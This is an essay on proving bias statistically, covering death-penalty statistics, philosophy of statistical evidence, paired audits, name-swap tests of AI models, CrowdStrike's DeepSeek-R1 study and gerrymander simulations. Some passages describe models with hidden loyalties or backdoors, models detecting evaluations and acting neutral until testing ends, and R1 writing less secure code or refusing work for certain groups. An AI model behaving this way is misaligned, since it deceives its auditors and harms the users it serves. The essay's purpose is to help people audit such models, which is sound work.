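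Justice Blackmun answered the point about hundreds of juries by looking at the prosecutors, who decide whether to seek the death penalty. Lewis Slaton had been district attorney in McCleskey's county for 18 years when he testified. His office had no guidelines for that decision, and its lawyers did not have to record their reasons. Of the 17 people charged there with killing police officers between 1973 and 1979, only McCleskey received a death sentence. One other case reached the penalty stage, and that defendant, who had killed a Black officer, got life imprisonment. Seventeen cases are too few to be conclusive, but one office handled them all. Blackmun would have found a prima facie case, as the Court had in *Castaneda*, and required the state to explain.

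Later research has made the statewide pattern look worse. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* describes a 2019 study in which Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the Baldus cases to their final outcomes. They found that people convicted of killing white victims were 17 times more likely to be executed. This finding strengthens Brennan's argument about the system's risk but adds no information about McCleskey's jury.

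### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a statistic above 50 per cent, such as McCleskey's 59 per cent, is enough to meet the civil standard of proof, as it seems it should be. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) gives the standard counterexample. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organiser sues one spectator, about whom he knows nothing else. There is a 50.1 per cent probability that this man is a gatecrasher, but almost nobody thinks he should have to pay. If he should, the organiser could sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

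The other stock example grew out of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). Betty Smith said a bus had forced her off the road at night, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses along that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held this was not enough to prove that the bus was the defendant's. In the version in Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a blue bus hits someone and the defendant operates 80 per cent of the blue buses in town. Many people who would refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time, although the probability is the same.

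In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson explained the difference in terms of causation. If the witness saw the company's bus, the accident helped cause the testimony. The company's share of the town's buses has no such connection with the accident, and would have been the same if a rival's bus had hit the victim. Thomson argued that a court needs evidence appropriately causally linked to what this defendant did, because otherwise a correct verdict would be luck.

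Later writers looked for a more general principle. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. If the company's bus had been elsewhere, the witness would probably have said something different, so a court relying on the witness would probably not have blamed the company, while a court relying on market share still would have. They also doubted that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, and argued instead that people have less incentive to obey the law if their liability depends on statistics that their own conduct doesn't change.

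Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), connects legal proof more directly with knowledge. A juror who has only the rodeo figures does not know that this spectator is a gatecrasher, however high the percentage of gatecrashers, because the juror cannot rule out that he is one of those who paid. Martin Smith has suggested a related test, based on whether an error would need explaining. If an honest-looking witness turns out to be wrong, there must be an explanation, such as poor light or a grudge, but none is needed if the spectator turns out to have paid, because 499 people did.

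Sceptics reply that all evidence is statistical in the end. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that a court trusts an eyewitness only because of a generalisation about how often such witnesses are right. David Kaye (1979) explained the gatecrasher case differently. He argued that a claimant who offers only a headcount has usually failed to look for better evidence or is hiding it, which should itself lower the probability that the claim is true. This explains many real cases, perhaps including some bus cases, but not a version in which everybody knows that no other evidence exists.

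Courts sometimes compromise by dividing liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, but could not show which company had made it. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Over many cases each company pays for roughly the harm it did, as under the $10,000 formula, and the court does not have to decide which company harmed which woman. This works for money, which can be divided, but a court cannot apply a figure such as 59 per cent to an execution in the same way.

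### Judging the reviewer

These objections apply fully to the rival who lost one near-tie. A's total of 240 would be the same whether that win was fair or biased, so an investigator who blamed bias for it would have done so either way. The investigator's belief is therefore insensitive, and the total has no special causal link to that one choice. The rival's case is also weaker than the rodeo organiser's, because only the organiser starts with a probability above 50 per cent.

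A finding about the reviewer is different, because the reviewer made all 400 choices. A tilt would have caused the surplus, which is the connection Thomson requires. The finding is also fairly sensitive, because if the reviewer had been neutral, A would almost certainly have won about 200 times, leaving no surplus to explain. It also gives reviewers a reason to be neutral, since they can avoid the accusation that way.

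The objection still applies to two parts of the argument. First, the starting figure of one biased reviewer in 1,000 describes reviewers in general, just as the rodeo figures describe spectators in general. If it were one in 100,000, the same record would mean only a 3 per cent probability that this reviewer is biased. Second, on Moss's account, an investigator does not know that the reviewer is biased until he has ruled out the innocent explanations, including luck. Luck is a serious possibility if he found this reviewer by searching the records of 50,000 others. Another 400 decisions by the same reviewer would largely settle whether it was luck, because a neutral reviewer who had been lucky once would probably return to about 200.

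The law already distinguishes between finding a pattern and finding bias in an individual decision in much the same way. A court that finds a pattern can order the employer to change its conduct without identifying any victims, as Livingston notes in *Chin*. It leaves the harder questions for claims by individuals. A ministry could likewise stop using a reviewer with a proven bias, even though A might have won most of its contracts fairly.

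This reasoning applies better to an AI reviewer than it did to Georgia's juries. If one model with the same instructions decided all 400 contests, its record is that of a single decision-maker, like one jury commission's list. A rival who wants to know whether bias affected her own bid can ask for that decision to be rerun with the companies' names swapped.

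## Controlled tests: paired applicants, fictitious résumés and altered prompts

In a paired test, an investigator makes two cases identical except for group membership, submits both to the same decision-maker and compares the results. Swapping the names on two bids is one form of this test. Civil rights groups tested landlords and employers this way long before language models existed.

The method removes confounders before the decision, so nobody has to adjust for them afterwards. If an investigator writes the résumés and randomly assigns Black-sounding names to some of them, the two groups will on average have the same experience, education and other characteristics. A missing factor can then distort the comparison only by chance, whereas earlier work experience might have distorted the comparison in *Bazemore*. The qualifications also can't reflect a supervisor's biased ratings, because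 the investigator invented them.

### A lie about vacant apartments

Havens Realty owned an apartment complex in a suburb of Richmond, Virginia. A local nonprofit, Housing Opportunities Made Equal, sent two testers to find out whether the company practised racial steering, which means directing renters towards or away from a building because of their race. According to their complaint, the company told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no apartments available, and told Kent Willis, who was white, that it did.

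Coleman had not wanted to rent an apartment and had expected a lie, so it was unclear whether she had suffered an injury that allowed her to sue. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that she had. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and the company had allegedly denied her that. Willis had no such claim because the company had told him the truth. The nonprofit could also sue if the steering had hampered its housing advice and drained its resources. Coleman's claim as a tester still failed because she had missed the statute's 180-day deadline.

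The *Havens* ruling depends on the wording of a housing statute, and the Supreme Court has since been wary of extending it, calling it an unusual case in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Employment law is less settled. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters describe the legal standing of groups that test employers as unresolved. They also consider it unclear whether statistics from such a test could win a Title VII case without other evidence, though the results could help an agency decide whom to investigate. The EEOC can bring a charge without an individual complaint, but it averaged only 13 such charges a year under Title VII between 2016 and 2019.

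### Which employers, and which jobs

In the best-known résumé experiment, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Employers called back about 10 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. This was strong evidence of discrimination in the market, but it did not identify which employers had discriminated. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which Mullainathan wrote with three colleagues, says that the law has to identify a concrete decision that discrimination affected, so that a claimant can name a defendant.

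Kline and colleagues designed a much larger experiment to identify which companies discriminated. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers. They aimed to test 125 jobs at each company, all in different counties, so that one prejudiced manager could not determine a whole company's result. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 per cent of those with distinctively Black names.

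The gap of 2.1 percentage points varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. Their method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that are innocent, to 5 per cent, which an ordinary 5 per cent significance test does not do. About one of the 23 might therefore have been flagged by mistake.

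The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have cleared all of them. Some résumés also listed a political club, which allowed a test for political bias. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary from a research network on poverty, reports no statistically significant difference in contact rates along political lines. But only about one application in 25 listed such a club, so the experiment could have missed a penalty of about one percentage point.

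Identifying a single job that discriminates is harder still. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and contacts two of the four without regard to race. There are six possible pairs, so one time in six it will contact only the two applicants with white-sounding names. Without information about other employers, that result is weak evidence of discrimination.

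Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, use results from many jobs to interpret the result from each one. Suppose employers contacted two of the four applicants for each of 600 jobs. If none of them discriminated, they would contact only the two white applicants for about 100 jobs. If they did so for 300 jobs, chance could explain no more than about 100 of those, so employers probably discriminated in at least 200 of the 300, or 67 per cent. In a 2020 working-paper version, Kline and Walters applied a more refined calculation to real experiments and estimated that employers were discriminating in at least 72 per cent of the jobs with this pattern in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, and at least 85 per cent in a more recent experiment.

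Sending more applications to each job gives stronger evidence about that job. If five of ten applicants are white, an employer that ignores race and contacts five applicants will choose exactly the five white ones only once in 252 times. Kline and Walters estimate that 17 per cent of employers discriminate by race, and that sending ten applications to each job would detect 7 to 10 per cent of the discriminating jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 jobs, the test would flag 12 to 17 of the 170 that discriminate and at most one or two of the 830 that do not. Roughly nine in ten flagged jobs would be discriminating, but more than 150 discriminating jobs would go undetected.

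Sending an employer hundreds of applications would improve detection, but no ordinary employer could treat them all as real. The calculation also assumes that the employer judges each application independently, which is false if a manager contacts the first good applicant and ignores the rest.

### Why a model is easier to test

An investigator can give a language model the same application a thousand times, and if each run starts a new session, the model retains nothing from the earlier runs. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law therefore suits algorithms better than the people it was written for. They emphasize three properties of algorithms. Algorithms are consistent, because they apply the same criteria with the same weights to every input. They are replicable, because an investigator can run them again under controlled conditions.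 They are also "flat", because each is a single fixed process, whereas a manager's decision combines stated criteria with unconscious bias, office culture and mood.

Many scholars worry that nobody can see how a large model reaches its decisions. Kim and Eisler reply that human thought is also opaque, and that courts have always judged it partly by its results. An investigator can also remove a suspect feature from a model, or retrain it on different data, and measure how the disparity changes, which nobody can do with a human manager.

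They blame the lack of successful lawsuits on missing information. Rejected applicants may not know that an algorithm was involved, and they see only their own results. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received only rejections, one of them in less than an hour. Another applicant ran a paired test herself. According to the EEOC, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her immediately, then offered her an interview when she submitted the same application with a later date of birth. The company settled for $365,000.

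Few applicants will think of doing that, so Kim and Eisler propose letting testers sue over algorithms, as Coleman could sue over apartments. They would also require employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by group, and let regulators demand aggregate results without asking for trade secrets.

Kim and Eisler's case is strongest for replicability. Consistency needs a qualification, because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Kim and Eisler point out that each answer is a draw from a fixed distribution, so the overall rates remain stable. But that applies only to repeated runs of the same prompt. A fixed process can still treat two similar prompts quite differently, and a model with a backdoor responds consistently to its trigger.

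Flatness is the most doubtful of the three when a model is suspected of a secret loyalty, because a model with one set of weights can still show favouritism in only a few important cases. This matters less for Kim and Eisler's own argument, since a disparate-impact claim concerns the total disparity.

### Running one decision again

The rival who lost a single near-tie can learn about her own contract because the decision can be rerun. The investigator first obtains the version of the model that made the decision, with the same instructions, documents and settings. She then swaps the two companies' names and changes nothing else in the bids. Finally, she runs the original and swapped bids many times in separate sessions and compares how often the same bid wins.

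She also has to vary the order of the bids. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gave 20 language models pairs of candidates for promotions, loans and other benefits. In his experiment on gender, the models chose the candidate listed first 57.2 per cent of the time. The table gives invented results for company A's winning bid, with 500 runs for each combination of name and position.

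| Name on the bid | Wins when listed first | Wins when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| The rival | 58% | 46% | 52% |

The bid is 12 percentage points more likely to win under A's name. With 1,000 runs under each name, the standard deviation of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the effect is more than five standard deviations from zero. Being listed first also adds 12 points. An investigator who compared A's name in first place with the rival's name in second place would find a 24-point gap and wrongly attribute all of it to the name.

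These figures are only weak evidence for the rival. If the name can only help A, it accounts for 12 of every 64 wins, so the probability that it decided her contract is about 19 per cent. Suppose that in another contest the winning bid succeeds 97 per cent of the time under A's name and 4 per cent under the rival's. The name decided at least 93 of every 97 wins, so the company that lost has strong evidence that the name decided its own case. Reruns give each loser a separate figure, whereas the record of 400 near-ties gave every loser the same average of one in six.

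Exchanging the names can also distinguish the two reviewers whose totals looked identical. If a reviewer ignores the bids and gives A a 60 per cent chance each time, the exchange will lower the chance of the bid first labelled A from 60 to 40 per cent in every contest. If a reviewer reads carefully but has a bias, the result will reverse completely in some contests and stay the same in others. An investigator can run this test on a model in an afternoon, but nobody could have reconvened Warren McCleskey's jury to decide the same case with a Black victim.

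A company's name, however, may tell the model something relevant to the choice. If the model has read that A delivers on time and its rival does not, it may prefer A's bid for a good reason. A buyer may legitimately consider a supplier's reputation, whereas the law does not let an employer justify a preference for white names by saying that they predict better work. The investigator can put both companies' delivery records in the file and tell the model to use nothing else, or substitute invented companies and vary only which of them A owns. If the model still prefers A or the company A owns, reputation is a much less plausible explanation.

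Another version of the case with neutral labels, such as "Supplier 1" and "Supplier 2", can show whether the model favours A or penalises the rival. Swapping the names alone measures the two effects together.

### Models that favour different groups

Rozado's gender experiment used each pair of documents twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time. Across 23,983 choices about benefits such as university places, mortgages and promotions, the models chose women 56.4 per cent of the time. When Rozado removed the line stating the candidate's gender but kept the names, the figure fell only to 54.1 per cent, presumably because the models could still infer gender from the names.

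The preference almost disappeared when the choice would harm the person selected. The models chose men 51.3 per cent of the time when asked whom to lay off, evict or blame for a failed project. If the models had a general preference for women, one would expect them to spare women from layoffs about as often as they favoured them for promotions. Even among the decisions that would benefit the person selected, two medical ones showed no significant difference. The way an investigator asks for a choice therefore seems to affect whether a bias appears.

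Knowledge at Wharton describes a study that found effects in the same direction. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral job applications that differed only in names and pronouns. The models rated women and members of racial minorities slightly above white men, often by a few percentage points. The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions or removed the interview transcripts. The article suggests that developers may have overcorrected for bias during training, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

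Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover with more than 43,000 simulated decisions, such as how much to lend to a small business owner. When every other detail was the same, age and religion affected the amounts, and gender affected them in some models. Older people often did better but sometimes did worse. One model sometimes rewarded a trait that another penalised.

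An older experiment with much smaller models produced an advantage for white candidates. Zollo and colleagues generated 250 résumés and made four copies of each, with a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five models summarised the résumés, and another model, acting as a hiring manager, used the summaries to choose whom to interview. When Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries, white candidates received interviews at a rate about 5 per cent higher than Black and Hispanic candidates. A standard measure of summary quality, based on how much wording a summary shares with a reference text, gave similar scores for all four groups, so a company that checked only that measure would have missed the disparity.

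An investigator therefore can't infer the direction of one model's bias from an audit of another. Averaging across models or tasks is also risky, because opposite biases can cancel out, as they did in the companies' treatment of men and women.

### Insecure code for Tibet

Race and sex are easy to test because a name can signal either. A customer's political associations are nearly as easy to change. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports how such changes affected code generated by DeepSeek-R1, a model released by a Chinese company in January 2025.

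The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The descriptions were irrelevant to the programming. They gave the model each combination of task and description five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of each program on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the model themselves instead of using DeepSeek's app, so that any filters in the app could not affect the answers.

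When the prompt did not describe the customer, R1 wrote insecure code 19 per cent of the time. Lawfare puts the figure for one Western open-source model at 16 per cent. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is about 43 per cent, or 8 percentage points. The company also reports that mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, led to significantly less secure code.

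The Tibet figure on its own is weaker evidence than it appears. Each description produced 250 programs. If the baseline also came from 250, the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations on a rough calculation that treats the programs as independent. With 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, chance alone should produce one or two increases that large. The pattern across several descriptions that mention the same group is more persuasive, but CrowdStrike does not give the combined rates needed to measure it.

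The scoring could also have introduced some bias. The model that rated the code agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 85 programs. Random mistakes would tend to make a real difference look smaller. But if a program's text mentioned Uyghurs, the word might also have affected the rating. The researchers could have prevented this by removing such words before rating the code.

R1's refusals are clearer evidence of different treatment. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" in its written reasoning, planned the program in detail and then refused to provide it. The refusals also complicate the comparison of code quality, because the tasks R1 accepted for Falun Gong may have been easier or harder than those it refused.

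CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code varied, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure programs. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad qualities, and that this affected its code. Researchers call such a spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike also stresses that these words do not produce insecure code every time, only more often on average. Even if the difference is real, it is evidence that R1 wrote worse code for some customers because of who they were, not that anyone wanted it to.

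CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller version of R1, but this only partly confirms the result because DeepSeek had trained the smaller model on R1's answers. In a follow-up, the website R1 built for a Uyghur group repeatedly had severe security flaws, including an administration page that anyone could open, while the flaws in a football fan club's website were less serious. Because DeepSeek published R1, another laboratory can repeat the test on the same version, with more runs and a rating model that is not given the customer's identity.

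### What a controlled test can miss

Small changes in a test can reverse its result. In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 questions meant to provoke offensive answers, then asked four chatbots the versions about women. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B appeared the most likely to respond offensively. With the questions from Mistral-7B alone, it appeared the fairest of the four. A developer or an accuser could choose the questions that favor their own case, so both sides should settle the wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

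The test should also resemble the model's actual work. Zollo and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when each answered single questions, but behaved worse in longer conversations. Most résumé audits ask for a single choice, whereas an AI adviser may work with a minister for months. Experiments on human employers have a similar gap. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that fictitious applications can reveal who gets a first call but may miss bias later in hiring.

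A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. If the developer later updates the model, a rerun on the new version is weak evidence of how the old one awarded a contract. To keep reruns possible, a ministry has to save the model's version, instructions, settings and documents, and arrange continued access to that version. Without those records and that access, a losing bidder would be in much the same position as the police officers in *Chin* after the Port Authority destroyed its promotion folders.

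A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test prompts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model with a secret loyalty could then behave neutrally until the test was over. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a loyalty, and that half of disloyal models would hide it and pass. If neutral models always pass, passing the test lowers the probability only to about 5 per cent. A large bias in a well-designed test is much more informative, because a model trying to look neutral would have no reason to show one.

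Real cases from the model's own files make better tests than invented ones because they look like ordinary work. But swapping names can make a case implausible. If a famous aircraft maker's name replaces that of a bicycle repair shop with three employees, the mismatch gives the model good evidence that the case is a test.

Changing names is least likely to catch favouritism that does not depend on a name. Suppose a model advises a ministry to require a technical standard that only one company can meet. The company's name may not appear in the request or the answer, so there would be no name to change. An investigator could instead invent a similar market in which a different company benefits from the standard, and see whether the advice changes. This works if the model relies on the facts she supplies, but it may fail if the model has learned to recommend that standard regardless. The model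 would then give the same advice in every version of the test, and the original company would benefit every time a ministry followed it.

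## Proving that a faction was favoured: patronage cases and electoral maps

When a model recommends a technical standard that only one company can meet, there is no company name that an investigator could swap to test for bias. She can still estimate how often a neutral adviser would have recommended something that helped the company. Experts have made similar estimates for years in lawsuits over whether electoral maps favour a political party. An older line of cases concerns party favouritism in government jobs, where the evidence resembles that in an ordinary employment suit.

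### Party loyalty and public jobs

Patronage means giving public jobs to a party's supporters. In December 1970 Richard Elrod, a Democrat, took over from a Republican as sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago. His office dismissed or threatened to dismiss Republican employees who had no Democratic sponsor. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this violated the First Amendment, which protects political belief and association. The five justices in the majority did not all give the same reasons, but they agreed on the narrow point that the government may not dismiss an employee for his politics if he does his job satisfactorily and the job involves neither policymaking nor confidential advice.

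*Branti v. Finkel* (1980) concerned a new Democratic public defender in Rockland County, New York, who planned to dismiss six of his nine assistants. With one possible exception, the nine lawyers he would keep or hire were all Democrats chosen by Democratic legislators or town chairmen. The Court held that the government must show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job well. Justice Stevens wrote that a governor may want speechwriters who share his beliefs, but that nobody could seriously claim that Republicans make better football coaches for a state university.

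Ten years later, in *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Court extended the rule from dismissals to hiring, promotions, transfers and recalls from layoffs. Governor James Thompson of Illinois had frozen state hiring in 1980 and required his office's permission for every exception. The freeze covered about 60,000 posts, and more than 5,000 of them fell vacant each year. According to the complaint, the governor's office checked whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries, had given the party money or work, and had the support of its local officials. The vote was five to four, and Justice Scalia argued in dissent that patronage was an old tradition that had kept the parties strong.

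Courts generally decide patronage claims using a test from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board refused to renew Fred Doyle's teaching contract after he told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress. The board also complained that he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that his protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The board could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court did not want speaking out to make a weak teacher harder to dismiss, and Doyle eventually lost. Under Title VII, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision is still liable, but the claimant can recover less.

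The same-decision test can help a rejected applicant when the choice was close. Suppose two applicants for a clerk's job are equally good, and the rejected one proves that party influenced the choice. The official must then show that he would probably have picked the other applicant anyway. In a true tie the chance of that is only 50 per cent, so the official loses the case. The rejected applicant's difficulty is in first proving that politics influenced this particular choice, and usually that the official knew his politics.

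### The Chicago lists

Michael Shakman, a lawyer, ran for a seat at the Illinois constitutional convention against the candidate of Chicago's Democratic organisation. In 1969 he sued, arguing that the organisation's control of public jobs gave it a large campaign workforce. The city agreed to court orders that banned firing for political reasons from 1972 and, for most jobs, hiring for political reasons from 1983.

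The mayor's office continued to favour political workers in secret. After federal agents searched City Hall in 2005, a list came to light that matched more than 5,000 job-seekers with the politicians, union officials and others who had sponsored them. In 2006 a jury convicted Robert Sorich, an aide who handled patronage for the mayor, of mail fraud. His office had sent city departments the names of its chosen candidates, and managers then held sham interviews and filled in the rating forms so that those candidates scored highest.

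A list like this is much better evidence than the share of Democrats on the payroll, which would be high in Chicago under any system of hiring. It identifies the favoured people before the decisions, so an investigator can check whether they did better than other applicants. If 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs and 40 of them are on the list, a random draw would give jobs to about two of the 40. If 30 of them get jobs, chance is not a plausible explanation. The sponsors may have recommended good candidates, but an expert could not test that explanation by controlling for interview scores, because the managers had written the scores to fit the list.

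### Simulated maps

Most American states redraw their U.S. House districts every ten years, after the census, and in many of them the legislature draws the map. A partisan gerrymander is a map designed to win more seats for one party. The mapmaker can "crack" the other party's supporters, spreading them out so that they fall short of a majority in each district, or "pack" them into a few districts that they win with far more votes than they need.

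The binomial formula from *Castaneda* cannot measure whether an electoral map favours a party. Neighbours tend to vote alike, and a party whose supporters are concentrated in cities can win half the votes but well under half the seats, even on a map drawn without regard to party. The expected number of seats depends on where people live and on the rules for drawing districts, so experts estimate it by drawing many other maps.

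The expert first writes down the neutral criteria. Usually the districts must have equal populations, each must be in one piece and reasonably compact, and the map should split few counties and towns. A computer then draws thousands of maps that meet these criteria, building each one by joining neighbouring precincts partly at random. For each map, the expert adds up the votes cast in each district's precincts in past elections and counts the districts each party would have won. Finally, the expert checks where the legislature's map falls among the others.

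If the legislature's map were another draw from the same process, the chance that it would favour one party more than all *N* simulated maps would be at most 1 in *N* + 1. With 500 maps, that is about 0.2 per cent.

Pennsylvania's Republican legislature drew the state's 18 districts in 2011. The next year, Democratic candidates won 50.8 per cent of the statewide vote but only five seats, where they averaged about 76 per cent of the vote. Republicans won the other 13, averaging about 60 per cent. The seats split the same way in 2014 and 2016.

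Jowei Chen, a political scientist who testified for the challengers, simulated 500 maps using only neutral criteria. None gave Republicans more than 10 seats. He accepted that geography gave them a small advantage, but not nearly enough to explain the 13 seats they won under the 2011 map. Because the legislature might have been protecting sitting members of Congress, he simulated another 500 maps that also protected them, and none gave Republicans 13 seats. The 2011 map also split 28 counties, whereas the maps in his first set split between 11 and 16, so respect for county boundaries could not explain the Republican advantage.

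In *League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania v. Commonwealth* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the map under the state constitution's requirement that elections be "free and equal". The court imposed a new map, and that November each party won nine seats.

Chen's method assumes that his maps represent all the lawful ones, which nobody can list. The mathematician Wesley Pegden, who also testified, used a method that avoids this assumption. His program started from the enacted map and made a long series of small random changes, keeping every version lawful. A neutral map should not become less partisan under almost all such changes. In *Assessing Significance in a Markov Chain without Mixing* (2017), he and two colleagues proved that a randomly chosen lawful map has a probability of at most √(2*ε*) of being among the most partisan fraction *ε* of the versions in its series.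 If *ε* is one in a million, the limit is about 0.14 per cent.

### Why *Rucho* failed despite strong statistics

The legislators behind the North Carolina map in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) had stated its purpose, so statistical evidence was hardly needed to prove it. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the Republicans in charge had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones, and Republicans won ten seats in 2016. One of the legislators explained that he thought electing Republicans was better for the country, and that he had stopped at ten seats because he did not believe an eleventh was possible.

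In her dissent, Justice Kagan described two sets of simulations that gave consistent results. One expert used the legislature's own criteria apart from party, and the other used more general criteria. The table compares both sets with Chen's first set for Pennsylvania.

| State and seats | Simulated maps | Republican seats in the simulations | Republican seats in the enacted map |
|---|---|---|---|
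| Pennsylvania, 18 | 500 | Never more than 10 | 13 |
| North Carolina, 13 (legislature's criteria) | 3,000 | Never more than 9; 6 or 7 in 77% of maps | 10 |
| North Carolina, 13 (general criteria) | 24,518 | 9 or fewer in over 99% of maps | 10 |

The Court heard the case together with one from Maryland, where Democrats had wanted to win a seventh seat out of eight. Population changes required them to move about 10,000 people out of the Sixth District, which a Republican held. They moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in, and a Democrat won the seat.

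Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, called both maps "highly partisan, by any measure" but held that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. The U.S. Supreme Court had long accepted that legislators may consider their party's interests to some extent when they draw districts. A court would therefore have to decide how much was too much, and Roberts found no rule in the Constitution for doing so.

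He also doubted that anyone could say what a fair map was. A fair map might have many competitive districts, but then a narrow statewide lead could win nearly every seat. It might give each party seats in proportion to its votes, but the Constitution does not require that, and a mapmaker would have to pack and crack voters to achieve it. Or it might follow traditional criteria such as compactness, which tend to pack the supporters of a party that is strong in cities.

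Kagan proposed lining up the simulated maps from most Democratic to most Republican and measuring how far the enacted map was from the median. Roberts objected that the median would depend on criteria chosen by the gerrymanderers, so the same map could be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. He also asked whether a map could lawfully be 20, 40 or 60 per cent away from the median.

The first objection is weak against the North Carolina map, because two experts with different criteria both found it extreme. The second is harder to answer. In *Castaneda*, the law allowed no ethnic preference, however small, so the threshold of two or three standard deviations only measured how sure a court could be that ethnicity had affected the selection. Setting a threshold for partisan maps would require deciding how much favouritism the law permits, which simulations cannot determine.

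The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that state constitutions can supply a standard, as Florida's does by forbidding maps drawn to favour a party. But state judges do not always agree on what their constitutions require. North Carolina's highest court struck down a partisan map in 2022 and reversed itself the next year, after an election had changed its majority.

### Separating race from party

Federal courts still hear claims that a state drew its districts by race. Since most Black voters in many Southern states support Democrats, a map that hurts one group usually hurts the other. Take an area where 30 per cent of voters are Black and the rest are white. If 90 per cent of the Black voters and 35 per cent of the white voters are Democrats, about 52 per cent of the Democrats are Black. A mapmaker who moved Democrats out of a district there without looking at race would still move a disproportionate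 number of Black voters.

That was South Carolina's defence in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). The legislature wanted to make a district around Charleston safer for Republicans, and moved about 30,000 Black residents out of it. A trial court found that the legislature had sorted voters by race. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Alito wrote that courts must presume that legislators act in good faith, and that challengers must rule out politics as the explanation. One of the challengers' experts had simulated thousands of maps without requiring the district to stay Republican, so his maps could not show whether a legislature pursuing that goal would have needed to consider race. The challengers also offered no map that achieved the same partisan result with a better racial balance, and Alito counted this against them.

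In dissent, Kagan would have deferred to the trial judges, who had heard the witnesses and found that the mapmakers used racial data to secure their partisan goal. Using race as a stand-in for party is still racial sorting. An expert can look for it by checking whether the mapmakers moved white precincts as often as Black precincts that voted just as heavily for Democrats.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) applied similar reasoning to Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 so that voters could challenge a map based on its results. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but only one of its six districts had a Black majority. A federal judge held that the Act probably required a second such district. When the state drew one, other voters sued, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the new district was an unconstitutional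 racial gerrymander because the Act had not required it.

Alito, again writing for the majority, set new conditions for Section 2 claims. The challengers must offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's lawful goals as well as the state's own map does. Those goals include partisan ones, such as a particular margin of victory for an incumbent. Challengers must also show that racial groups vote differently in ways that party affiliation does not explain, and any wider evidence they offer must focus on present-day intentional discrimination.

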